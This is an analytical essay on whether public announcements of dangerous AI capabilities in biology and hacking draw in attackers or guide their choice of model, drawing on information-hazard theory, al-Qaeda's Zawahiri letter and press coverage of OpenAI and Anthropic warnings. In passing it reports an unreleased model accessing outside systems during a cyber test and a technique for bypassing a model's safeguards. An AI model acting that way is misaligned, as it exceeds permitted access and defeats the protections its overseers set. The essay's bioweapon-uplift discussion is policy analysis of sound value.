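# Announcing dangerous AI capabilities: do the warnings attract attackers and tell them which model to use?

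## Capability announcements and the two ways they might help an attacker

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them for abilities that a terrorist or criminal could use, mainly in biology, chemistry and computer hacking, and publish much of what they find. Some government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and independent testers, such as the nonprofit METR, also publish much of what they find. Sometimes one of these publications contains a threshold announcement, which is a public statement that a model has reached a level of dangerous ability that its developer set in advance, or that the developer cannot rule this out.

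Developers say they disclose dangerous capabilities to keep others informed. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model might have crossed the company's highest level for hacking, and said the public and security specialists should hear about such a shift. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that publishing test results keeps society informed as models improve. But these documents are public, so would-be attackers can read them too.

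### What the tests measure

A dangerous capability evaluation measures what a model could contribute to an attack if nothing restrained it. Testers therefore often switch off the safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that normally stop a model from helping with harm. Anthropic did this for several biology tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the models in September 2026, because the ordinary version's frequent refusals lowered its scores. Such scores measure a model's capability but not its willingness, meaning how readily it complies with harmful requests. Someone seeking to misuse a model needs it to be both capable and willing.

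Some tests are sets of questions that human experts also answer. Others are long tasks that a program grades, or sessions in which specialists work with the model and rate how helpful it is. Anthropic's specialists used a scale that runs from no more help than a textbook or simple web search to the insight of a world-leading expert.

That scale is a rough measure of uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm beyond what other available tools allow. A controlled trial measures uplift more directly. In trials that Anthropic described in 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had a Claude model without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the group with the model scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

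Anthropic itself called trials of written plans imperfect proxies for building a weapon, because they leave out materials, hands-on skill and persistence. It found no evidence of uplift in a 2024 laboratory pilot, but the pilot had only eight participants, and those with only the internet also did surprisingly well, so the result is hard to interpret.

What an attacker can learn from an announcement also depends on the baseline used. The lower biology threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A model can therefore pass the threshold without adding anything to what a rival product already offers. That baseline makes sense for a company deciding how carefully to guard its own product, but someone choosing a tool today would want a comparison with the other models available.

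### What a threshold commits a developer to

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two for each domain. At the High level, which in biology means the model could meaningfully help a novice make a known threat, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risk before releasing the model. At the Critical level, where a model could open a new kind of route to severe harm, OpenAI's duties begin during development, and it committed to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

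The August 2026 warning tested this. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, its upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for hacking, though it did not declare that it had. The company paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that within two weeks OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and was preparing a new version of the framework. By then, an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a cyber test.

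Anthropic has loosened one important commitment. Its original policy, as the research group GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, promised to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company declines to commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace.

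Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. A model at CB-2 could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type. For CB-1, Anthropic plans automated filters that check questions and answers in real time, exemptions for trusted users only, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. For CB-2, it plans protections at least as strong, covering a wider range of uses.

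These definitions change, so announcements from different months may use different thresholds. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) still set the threshold for novel weapons at significant help towards damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The test of replacing scarce experts came after a revision in May, which Anthropic (2026) described as a way to track the threat better.

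Publication now depends on regulation as well as company policy. GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document that maps its practices to Californian and European requirements. A developer would probably be less free to stay silent now than in 2023.

### Closed and open-weight models

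All these promises assume that the developer keeps control of the model. Developers keep control of a closed model because people can use it only through a provider, who can monitor, restrict or withdraw access. An open-weight model is a set of published files that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter, and that nobody can recall.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. A technique for bypassing their safeguards then prompted US export controls, and Anthropic withdrew both models. They returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. This would have been impossible with an open-weight model. Once users have their own copies, the developer cannot withdraw the model, read their conversations or add a filter,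 and users can alter the model, including its refusals.

A provider can also offer one closed model at two levels of protection. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the November versions of Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available to all users, whereas organisations must apply to use Mythos.

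Some people's assessment of the danger depends heavily on this kind of control. One commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, rates biological, chemical and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes, at least for models that users reach through a company's servers, because small-scale misuse will probably happen and be discovered before anything large, and the company can then withdraw the model. A company can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, however early the misuse is discovered.

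### When true information is dangerous

The usual vocabulary for harm of this kind comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An information hazard, as Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it, is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of Bostrom's types matter for announcements:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.
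- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or from the knowledge that something can be done, without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which might be guidance enough for a developer with the right preparation.
- An attention hazard is the added risk from drawing attention to a potent idea or fact, even one already public. If public debate dwells on defence against viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viruses are a promising place to look.

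Calling something an information hazard doesn't by itself mean that anyone should suppress it. The term covers risks, including those that never turn into harm, and risky information may still be worth sharing for its benefits. *What are information hazards?*, Convergence Analysis' plain-language guide to Bostrom's paper, makes both points.

Because the definition covers only true information, it would exclude any harm caused by a company exaggerating its model's powers to impress investors, even though a gullible attacker might still take up the idea. The definition can cover harm from a company's statement that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, since that statement can be true even if the model turns out not to have the ability.

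### The parts of an announcement

Anthropic's September 2026 system card contains every part that a threshold announcement might have, while OpenAI's August warning makes do with fewer.

Both announcements name a domain, so biosecurity officials, firms that make DNA to order and people who maintain important software can tell which of them need to prepare. An attacker could also learn that specialists consider AI relevant to this sort of attack. That is an idea hazard if the attacker had never thought of using AI this way, and an attention hazard if they had.

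The threshold label is more specific. Defenders can look it up in the developer's policy, see what the company has promised at that level and complain if it falls short. An attacker can use the label as a rough grade of the model's capability, and because the definition of CB-1 refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, an attacker could easily decide that it applies to them. But Anthropic has treated several successive models as having CB-1 capabilities, so the label alone would not help anyone choose among them.

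Scores give more detail, which outside researchers can use to follow progress from one model to the next and to question the developer's judgement. An attacker could use them to look for tasks a model does well. But the pages that report the scores may also put an attacker off, because Anthropic's testers recorded over-optimistic plans, guesses that looked like proper figures, and mistakes that users without expertise tended to carry forward.

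How much the scores help defenders is open to dispute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel, without stating how high a score would have triggered the next threshold. Mowshowitz still agreed with the decision on biology. If the complaint is fair, readers can see the scores rise but cannot use them to check Anthropic's decision. OpenAI's August warning included no scores, so attackers have less to work from, but outside critics also have nothing to check.

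Developers also compare their models with others, partly for safety reasons and probably partly to sell them. In its June launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic compared its model's hacking ability with that of every other model in the world. Defenders need some kind of comparison, since a new model that only matches an old one changes little. Attackers can use the same comparison to choose a model, though how much it helps them depends on whether they can get access. Anthropic initially reserved Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

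Describing a model's safeguards can help both defenders and attackers. Regulators and security staff can judge whether the protections suit the danger, and an attacker who learns that the provider monitors conversations may give up. The attacker may instead switch to a less guarded model, a response called displacement. A detailed description could also expose gaps in the safeguards, and Anthropic lists public safety among its reasons for redacting passages in its published risk reports.

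In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its best model would help novices with weapons, and in September 2026 it still found it hard to be sure whether a model passes CB-1. Defenders need to know about this uncertainty, because preparing for a possible danger differs from responding to a proven one. An attacker who reads closely would learn that the developer does not know whether the model is good enough, but one who sees only a headline would miss this.

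### The two charges

This leads to two accusations that are easy to confuse. One is that threshold announcements spread the idea of using AI for attacks, and the other is that they show attackers which model to choose.

One accusation is that announcements spread the idea of using AI to people who want to do harm but have not thought of it or taken it seriously. A headline giving only the domain and the label could be enough to reach them. The other is that announcements help people who have already decided to use AI choose the system that would serve them best. These people need scores, comparisons and an account of the safeguards. In Bostrom's terms, such details are closer to a data hazard, although the data describe models, not weapons.

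An announcement could help an attacker in one of these ways but not the other. OpenAI published its warning about Astra before the model was available, so the warning could have given someone the idea of an AI-assisted attack without pointing them to a model they could use. A table of results deep in a technical document will introduce few people to the idea of misusing AI, because almost everyone who reads that far already knows of it. But the table might help a determined reader choose a model, especially if it covers open-weight models, which providers can't withdraw after release.

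Both accusations could also be wrong. People may get the idea of using AI from films, news of real attacks or their own use of chatbots, and they may choose a model because it is free, familiar or popular with friends. To show that warnings give people the idea, we would want cases in which someone turned to AI after seeing one, and to show that they influence the choice of model, we would want evidence that attackers consult published results and act on them.

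The two kinds of help also need different remedies. A developer could remove every score and comparison from an announcement and still spread the idea that a model may help with an attack. If the developer announced nothing but independent testers kept publishing tables of results, a careful attacker could still use those tables to choose a model.

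## How a public warning can point an attacker to a weapon

### From a warning to an attempt

Someone who wants to kill a large number of people has a great many methods to choose from but little chance to test them, because each attempt takes time and money and risks arrest. Bostrom calls this a vast search task and argues that it gets much easier when someone draws the attacker's attention to a few especially potent methods. So the better defenders get at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their published conclusions are to attackers.

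A warning leads to harm only after several steps. The attacker has to hear it and believe it, which is more likely if it comes from a defence secretary, or from a company describing its own product, than from an anonymous forum post. Then the attacker has to put money and people into the new method, usually by taking them from another plan. Finally, the attempt has to work, which takes skills and materials that the warning doesn't provide. An attacker who gives up a workable bomb plot to pursue a weapon they can't make may well kill fewer people. A warning that exaggerates how easy a weapon is to make could therefore do less harm than an accurate one, which could lead attackers to a deadlier method that works.

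A warning can do harm by helping attackers find a method sooner, even if they would have found it anyway. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose one new weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and everyone will know about the design in ten years anyway. Publishing it today would extend the exposure from 20 years to 30, raising the design's contribution from 5% to 7.5% of the original risk. Bakerlee and Alexanian describe the difference as 2.5 percentage points of extra catastrophe risk, but on their assumptions it is 2.5% of the existing risk, so a 10% chance of catastrophe would become 10.25%. The calculation also leaves out any defences that people might build in the extra ten years.

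Secrecy can also draw attention to a danger. Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts to suppress a discussion often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and put more work into it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, which Bostrom calls rather dull but which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Secrecy that nobody notices doesn't carry this risk, but visibly withholding or withdrawing something that people already know exists does.

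### Zawahiri's letter

The best-documented case of a warning reaching an attacker comes from al-Qaeda. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Mohammed Atef, the group's military commander, about chemical and biological weapons. He said the group became aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that people could make them simply, from easily available materials. He also advised that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to begin. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005), a monograph for the US Army War College, quotes both passages.

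The letter became public by luck, after Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, paid $1,100 for two computers to replace a smashed laptop. A thief had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul on 12 November 2001, the night before the city fell. According to ArtsJournal's summary of Cullison's later account, Zawahiri had been the main user of one of them, a desktop holding nearly a thousand text documents dating back to 1997.

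There are good reasons to think the files are real. The Journal said US officials had confirmed their authenticity, and a US intelligence official separately told the Associated Press that al-Qaeda appeared to have used the machine, as Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* reported. The contents also fit known events. Cullison and Higgins's *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years* describes a letter, typed on the desktop in May 2001, that asked the anti-Taliban leader Ahmed Shah Massoud to grant an interview to a journalist called Karim Touzani. That September, two men posing as journalists, one with a passport in Touzani's name, set off a bomb while interviewing Massoud.

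The London-based Arabic newspaper Asharq al-Awsat also gained access to a Zawahiri computer from Kabul and serialised its messages in 2002. Raphaeli (2005), in *The Coded Messages of Ayman al-Zawahiri*, dates the computer's discovery to October 2001, which doesn't match Cullison's account, so it may have been a different computer or one of the dates may be wrong. The messages Raphaeli describes deal mainly with organisation and ideology, and include one that Zawahiri dated 19 April 1999, four days after the weapons letter. They support the general picture of Zawahiri's correspondence but don't independently confirm the passage about the enemy's concerns.

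Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to give American officials undeserved credit, so the letter is better evidence than a public boast would be. A blogger drew the obvious lesson in the title of a post on the day the Journal published its story, USS Clueless' *Giving the terrorists ideas* (2001). The post also quotes Zawahiri's view that these weapons were no less destructive than nuclear ones. He had apparently come to believe that they were both powerful and easy to make.

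### Whether the warnings caused the programme

In the passage of the letter that Bakerlee and Alexanian quote, Zawahiri wrote only about how al-Qaeda became aware of biological weapons. He did not write there that American fears were the reason the group decided to build any. People who work on biosecurity often retell the letter as if he had. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that US concern over bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Bakerlee and Alexanian tell course participants that al-Qaeda only became aware of biological weapons, and began pursuing them, because of the enemy's concerns.

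The dates leave room for doubt too. Leitenberg dates the start of al-Qaeda's biological effort to 1997 or 1998, so in April 1999 Zawahiri was probably looking back on a decision the group had already made. Leitenberg links the remark about the enemy to a television appearance in November 1997 by the US defence secretary, William Cohen, who used a bag of sugar to represent anthrax and greatly exaggerated what it could do to Washington. The timing is possible, but Leitenberg's only source for the link is a personal communication, and if the work began before that November, the broadcast came too late to prompt it.

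Al-Qaeda may have taken an interest in such weapons before any of this. The New York Review of Books quotes trial testimony from Jamal al-Fadl, a prosecution witness in the case over the 1998 US embassy bombings. He answered questions about visits with al-Qaeda members to a part of Khartoum linked to alleged chemical weapons work. Al-Qaeda had left Sudan by 1996. Harmouch (2025) reports in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that the group also paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan during the 1990s. If al-Fadl's account is right, Zawahiri's claim can't be literally true of chemical weapons for al-Qaeda as a whole. It could still be true of biological weapons, or of Zawahiri's own circle, since he led a separate Egyptian group that later merged with bin Laden's.

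Harmouch puts more weight on what al-Qaeda wanted. Bin Laden called getting weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, and the group wrote of them as a way for a weak side to offset the strength of the West. This explanation is compatible with Zawahiri's. Ideology and military weakness could explain why al-Qaeda wanted such weapons, while American warnings could explain why germs seemed affordable.

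Zawahiri also had a reason to stress how easy the weapons were. By Raphaeli's account, he was short of money and had to borrow from bin Laden and other donors for basic expenses, so in writing to a senior colleague about a new project, he would naturally have made it sound cheap and pointed out that the enemy feared it. Leitenberg reports that Zawahiri had also read a book about biological warfare and then listed publications he wanted. Leitenberg suspects the book was a 1970s survey from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, which made news worldwide.

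The letter is good evidence that warnings caught Zawahiri's attention, but much weaker evidence that al-Qaeda would otherwise have ignored these weapons. The warnings probably led al-Qaeda to work on them sooner or give them higher priority, but one letter isn't enough to establish by how much.

### What the programme achieved

Al-Qaeda followed Zawahiri's advice about specialists. A Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate looked for bacterial cultures in Europe, kept up with scientific conferences and sketched the layout of a laboratory, but wouldn't do the laboratory work himself. Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree in biological sciences, spent several months of 2001 doing that work near Kandahar. Leitenberg concludes from declassified papers and interrogation reports that the group never obtained a dangerous strain of anthrax. Zawahiri dismissed an early chemical project,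 with a budget of a few thousand dollars, as "wasted effort and money". In February 2002 the commander of US forces in Afghanistan reported that searches of more than 110 sites had found no evidence that al-Qaeda had made a chemical or biological weapon.

Others think al-Qaeda's biological programme got further. A presidential commission on weapons intelligence reported in 2005 that the programme was extensive and well organised and might have acquired several agents as early as 1999, though it noted that questions remained about the reliability of this reporting. One of its members told Leitenberg that the intelligence deserved at least as much scepticism as the earlier claims about Iraq's biological weapons. Harmouch writes that al-Qaeda did obtain anthrax strains and that only the US invasion stopped the work.

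If Leitenberg is right, the warnings led al-Qaeda to put some money and a few skilled people into a project that produced nothing, but on Harmouch's account they may have helped start a weapons program that only a war stopped.

### Japan, the anthrax hoaxes and official exaggeration

Japan's germ weapons programme is the other story people tell about a warning that backfired. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. In the popular version, Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who later ran the Japanese programme, heard of the ban and concluded that the banned weapons must be worth having. Lewis and colleagues, who don't mention Ishii, write that Japan learned from the Protocol that Western powers considered biological weapons useful, and that this inspired Japan to develop them and use them in the Second World War.

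They give this story one sentence and cite a 2017 review of a century of state programmes, which is thin support for a claim about motive. A document or witness from the time would be better evidence of what interested Ishii, but even then, an ambitious officer asking for a budget would have had good reason to mention the treaty wherever he first got the idea. The story deserves much less confidence than the Zawahiri letter. If it is true, it is more worrying, because Japan had the laboratories and money of a state and used the weapons.

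Anthrax hoaxes spread across the United States in the late 1990s after heavy publicity about bioterrorism. The publicity may have given hoaxers the idea, since an anthrax threat only frightens people who have heard of anthrax. But the evidence is mostly the order of events, which isn't enough to separate the effect of official warnings from that of news about earlier hoaxes. A hoax also needs no real weapon, so the episode is weak evidence about whether warnings produce attacks.

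The hoaxes distorted the picture of the threat. Leitenberg complains that people counted them as biological "events" in the statistics of the period. In 1997 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, cited a hoax in Washington as evidence of the range of weapons available to terrorists. Warnings may have encouraged hoaxes that officials then used to support further warnings.

In the monograph, Leitenberg himself makes the broader accusation that persistent official exaggeration was "almost certainly the single greatest factor" in provoking terrorists' interest in biological weapons. He documents the exaggeration thoroughly. Advocates of more preparation often said that an attack was a matter of when, not whether. Officials also began to use "bioterrorism" for any use of biological weapons, including by states. Carnegie Endowment (2006) highlighted Leitenberg's point that this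 made it easy to credit terrorists with the abilities of states.

The evidence that this influenced terrorists is much thinner, consisting mainly of the Zawahiri letter and the personal communication about Cohen, so "almost certainly" is too strong. Aum Shinrikyo had been trying to make biological agents since 1990, before most of the rhetoric that Leitenberg criticises, so groups can evidently get the idea without it.

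Leitenberg acknowledges that some people defend exaggeration as the only way to get governments to pay for defences, but history offers little support for this view. The US government appropriated almost $30 billion against bioterrorism in about four years, but only after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which were a far more powerful argument for spending than any exaggerated warning.

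### Interest without ability

People who wanted one of these weapons have rarely produced one that works. Peter Bergen, a journalist and terrorism analyst, reviewed the record in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) and found mostly crude weapons and failures. Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars, yet its nerve gas attack in a crowded subway killed 13 people. According to Leitenberg, the cult also spent four years on two biological agents without producing or dispersing either.

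Later groups did little better:

- Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. The former head of the CIA's operations against the bombers told Bergen that people died in the blasts, but that nobody was dying from the chlorine.
- Islamic State used chlorine dozens of times and made mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, but only at relatively low concentrations. This was a group with some 30,000 fighters, which at its height controlled and taxed more people than live in New York City.
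- Islamist militants tried to make the poison ricin in Britain in 2003 and in Germany in 2018, and Indian police arrested a doctor carrying material for it in 2025. None of them used it on anyone.

The British case also shows how retelling can make a failed effort sound alarming. Harmouch describes a toxin lab whose contents were meant for a mass poisoning. Leitenberg describes 22 castor beans, a coffee grinder and a handwritten recipe from the internet, and reports that government scientists found no ricin, although a colleague mistakenly told the police they had.

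The clearest exception in Bergen's account is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher working for the US government. Ivins already had training and access that other attackers lacked, and he had little need of a public warning to learn that anthrax was dangerous. Bergen points out that a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. For most of this period, an attacker who took the warnings seriously and switched from guns to biological weapons would probably have done less damage.

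Harmouch rejects the idea that al-Qaeda wasn't capable enough, and credits years of raids, arrests and intelligence work with preventing a successful attack. This may be partly right, since nobody knows what Sufaat would have managed with another two years in Kandahar. But Aum worked for years without such pressure and still failed with biological weapons. Leitenberg adds that Iraq, with the resources of a state, failed to produce a chemical weapon between 1971 and 1978. Outside pressure may explain why al-Qaeda ran out of time, but the work was also very hard.

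The disagreement matters because it affects what happens after a warning has made an attacker interested in a weapon. If the main barrier is difficulty, the interest does little harm until something makes the work easier. Bergen worries that AI and synthetic biology could do that, and he finds the current alarm more believable than the alarm before the Iraq war because it comes from leaders of the AI industry instead of politicians. An attacker might reason the same way, so a warning from people who know the technology could also be a more persuasive suggestion to pursue the weapon. An announcement that a model can help novices is partly an announcement that a weapon has become easier to make. According to Zawahiri's letter, his enemies had kept talking about how easy such weapons were to make.

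### Weighing disclosure in biotechnology

Biologists have had to decide what to publish for longer than AI companies have. Lewis and colleagues think these decisions shouldn't be treated as a simple choice between openness and secrecy, because either can backfire. They suggest considering the danger before doing the research, working out how much the information would help good and bad actors, and then disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

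Much of Lewis and colleagues' advice is about estimating how much a piece of information would help bad actors. Information is most dangerous if it gives people a significant ability to cause harm beyond what is already widely available. Many attacks need several pieces of knowledge, and the piece that is hardest to discover matters most. Particular care is needed with information that can substitute for other scarce resources an attacker lacks, and with findings that will become more dangerous when some technique gets cheaper. If the size of the danger is unclear, they would usually be cautious, since underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. They add that information which clarifies the danger is therefore very valuable, a point in favour of publishing careful tests.

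Lewis and colleagues apply this to three disputes, including one over mousepox, a relative of smallpox. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a genetic change to mousepox let the virus kill vaccinated mice. Some experts thought the paper revealed a way to make smallpox more dangerous, while others thought it was useful because it exposed the limits of vaccination and prompted work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues would require a strong case for publishing such a result, because the worst case is a threat to civilisation and the paper supplied a large part of the missing knowledge.

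The second dispute began in 2011, when two laboratories made a bird flu virus able to spread between mammals. An advisory board to the US government recommended against publishing the papers, which set off a long public argument. Publication could help someone build a dangerous strain, but it could also help health agencies recognise one emerging in nature. Lewis and colleagues conclude that either publishing or withholding the research makes one of these two threats worse.

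In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence. This caution may have done harm, because it limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment and made it harder to find out how serious the danger was. When other laboratories did get hold of the bacteria, their results contradicted the original claims that the toxin was new and that existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise it. Lewis and colleagues warn that a loud argument about whether to release information can be even worse than secrecy, because it publicises the information and lets bad actors learn which approaches experts fear most.

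They also ask who the bad actors are likely to be. If there are only a few and they are sophisticated, defenders lose little by discussing an idea that is easy to find, since those attackers probably have it already. If there are many unsophisticated ones, even an obvious idea can be risky to publicise, because a lot of them would never have thought of it alone. Zawahiri was a doctor and could have read decades of published research on biological weapons, but by his own account he still needed his enemies to point the weapons out.

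## What AI companies have said about biological weapons, and the charge that it spreads the idea

The enemy warnings Zawahiri described came mostly from government officials. Today many of the warnings about biological weapons come from AI companies, which sell the technology they are warning about. Their statements have become firmer since 2023 as their models have improved. Someone who read only the headlines would have noticed less change, because some headlines were firm long before the companies' statements were.

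### Forecasts and a "medium" rating

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Congress that people could misuse AI in the near future to "cause large-scale destruction, particularly in the domain of biology". That November Vice President Kamala Harris warned that AI-made bioweapons could endanger millions of lives. Matsakis (2023) reported both warnings in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, but argued that there wasn't yet enough evidence that a chatbot would help a bioterrorist more than a search engine would. When Congress worried about bomb recipes on the internet in the 1990s, homemade bombs had already killed hundreds of people, whereas the AI danger was still hypothetical in 2023.

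In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and rated it "medium" for chemical and biological threats, the second of four levels. OpenAI (2024) kept that rating in the December version of the model's system card because it had found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The company also wrote that its models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats", because that takes laboratory skills that the models can't replace.

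The coverage often lost this distinction. Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024) mentions experts further down, but its headline describes the model itself as making the weapons. Two other headlines were closer to what OpenAI had written but didn't mention that the help was for experts: Benzinga's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Says Its Latest Models Pose Bioweapons Creation Risk*, which credits the Financial Times, and *OpenAI Acknowledges New Models Increase Risk of Misuse To Create Bioweapons* (2024), which circulated through the technology site Slashdot. The Decoder, another technology site, put the medium rating in its headline.

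Several of these stories correctly reported that medium was the highest risk rating OpenAI had ever given a model. The company's rules at the time barred it from releasing any model that still scored above medium with its safeguards in place, so no OpenAI product on sale could have had a worse rating.

### "Can't rule it out"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a stricter set of safeguards than any earlier Claude model had. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold that required these safeguards, and that it might remove them if later tests cleared the model. It said it acted early mainly because its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution and because it wanted practice with the safeguards before they became essential.

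Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, also gave an interview to TIME. Perrigo's article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, has a sober headline but opens with the claim that the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists start a pandemic. Kaplan was the source of that claim, and he named two familiar diseases as examples of what someone might try to make. Several paragraphs later, he says that Anthropic wasn't claiming to know the model was risky, but that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

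Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* repeated both of Kaplan's statements, and its full headline also mentioned biological weapons. Coverage from NBC DFW, a Texas television station, was calmer and noted that Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, did not need the tighter controls.

In June, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level of its framework. It conceded that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions and couldn't definitively predict real-world misuse. It also pointed out that an attacker would still need a laboratory and sensitive materials.

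The description of the people whom such a model might help changed as the story spread:

- OpenAI's footnote defined them as novices "with basic relevant training".
- The main text of the same post described them as people with minimal expertise.
- Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) described them as people without a background in biology.
- Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, a Fortune article, included people with "no scientific background" in its summary.

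OpenAI itself started this drift by putting the narrower definition in a footnote. If the concern is that warnings spread the idea, the definition is probably the worst detail to get wrong, because a broader one widens the group of readers who might think the warning applies to them. The Fortune summary also called High OpenAI's highest risk tier, although Critical is above it. The article described models under ASL-3 as having met a more dangerous threshold, although Anthropic had explicitly said it had not concluded this about Opus 4.

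The Axios article was better than its headline suggests. It included a "reality check" explaining that OpenAI was not necessarily predicting new kinds of bioweapon. The word "imminent" went further than OpenAI's own timetable but turned out to be fair, because four weeks later OpenAI treated a product as High for the first time. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI hedged about as strongly as Anthropic had. It said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary.

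These hedges were honest and easy to find in the documents, but few people read system cards. Most readers probably heard the claims through interviews and news stories, which the companies had some control over. A developer can meet its duty to disclose by publishing a document, without also offering its chief scientist to a magazine or briefing a news site. It is only partly fair to blame the press for dropping the qualifications, because the companies helped produce the coverage.

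### Firmer claims in 2026

By early 2026, the companies were hedging less about their models' abilities and more about the practical consequences. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Anthropic based the protections for its next large model, Claude Opus 4.6, on capabilities the model had demonstrated. A year earlier, it had cited only capabilities it could not rule out. It was still unsure how uplift in tests would translate to the real world.

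Amodei wrote his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, for a much wider audience. It described a disturbed loner who could shoot up a school but probably couldn't build a nuclear weapon, and warned that powerful AI might let individuals make biological weapons capable of killing millions. The Irish Times (2026) quoted its worst case, "even destroying all life on Earth". Amodei was describing systems that did not exist yet but that he expected within a few years. Of these statements, the essay comes closest to what critics of publicity might fear, because it connects a recognisable type of violent person with a method.

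In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). The signatories asked Congress to require companies that sell custom-made DNA to check what their customers are buying. They wrote that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. They called the evidence about the present threat mixed but thought the trend was hard to dispute.

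Headlines again made stronger claims than the material they reported. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) covered the letter in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, whose headline said that AI was making bioweapons "too easy" to design and create. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* presented a result about answering questions as one about teaching amateurs. Outscoring an expert on a written test is some evidence, though not conclusive, that a model could teach a beginner.

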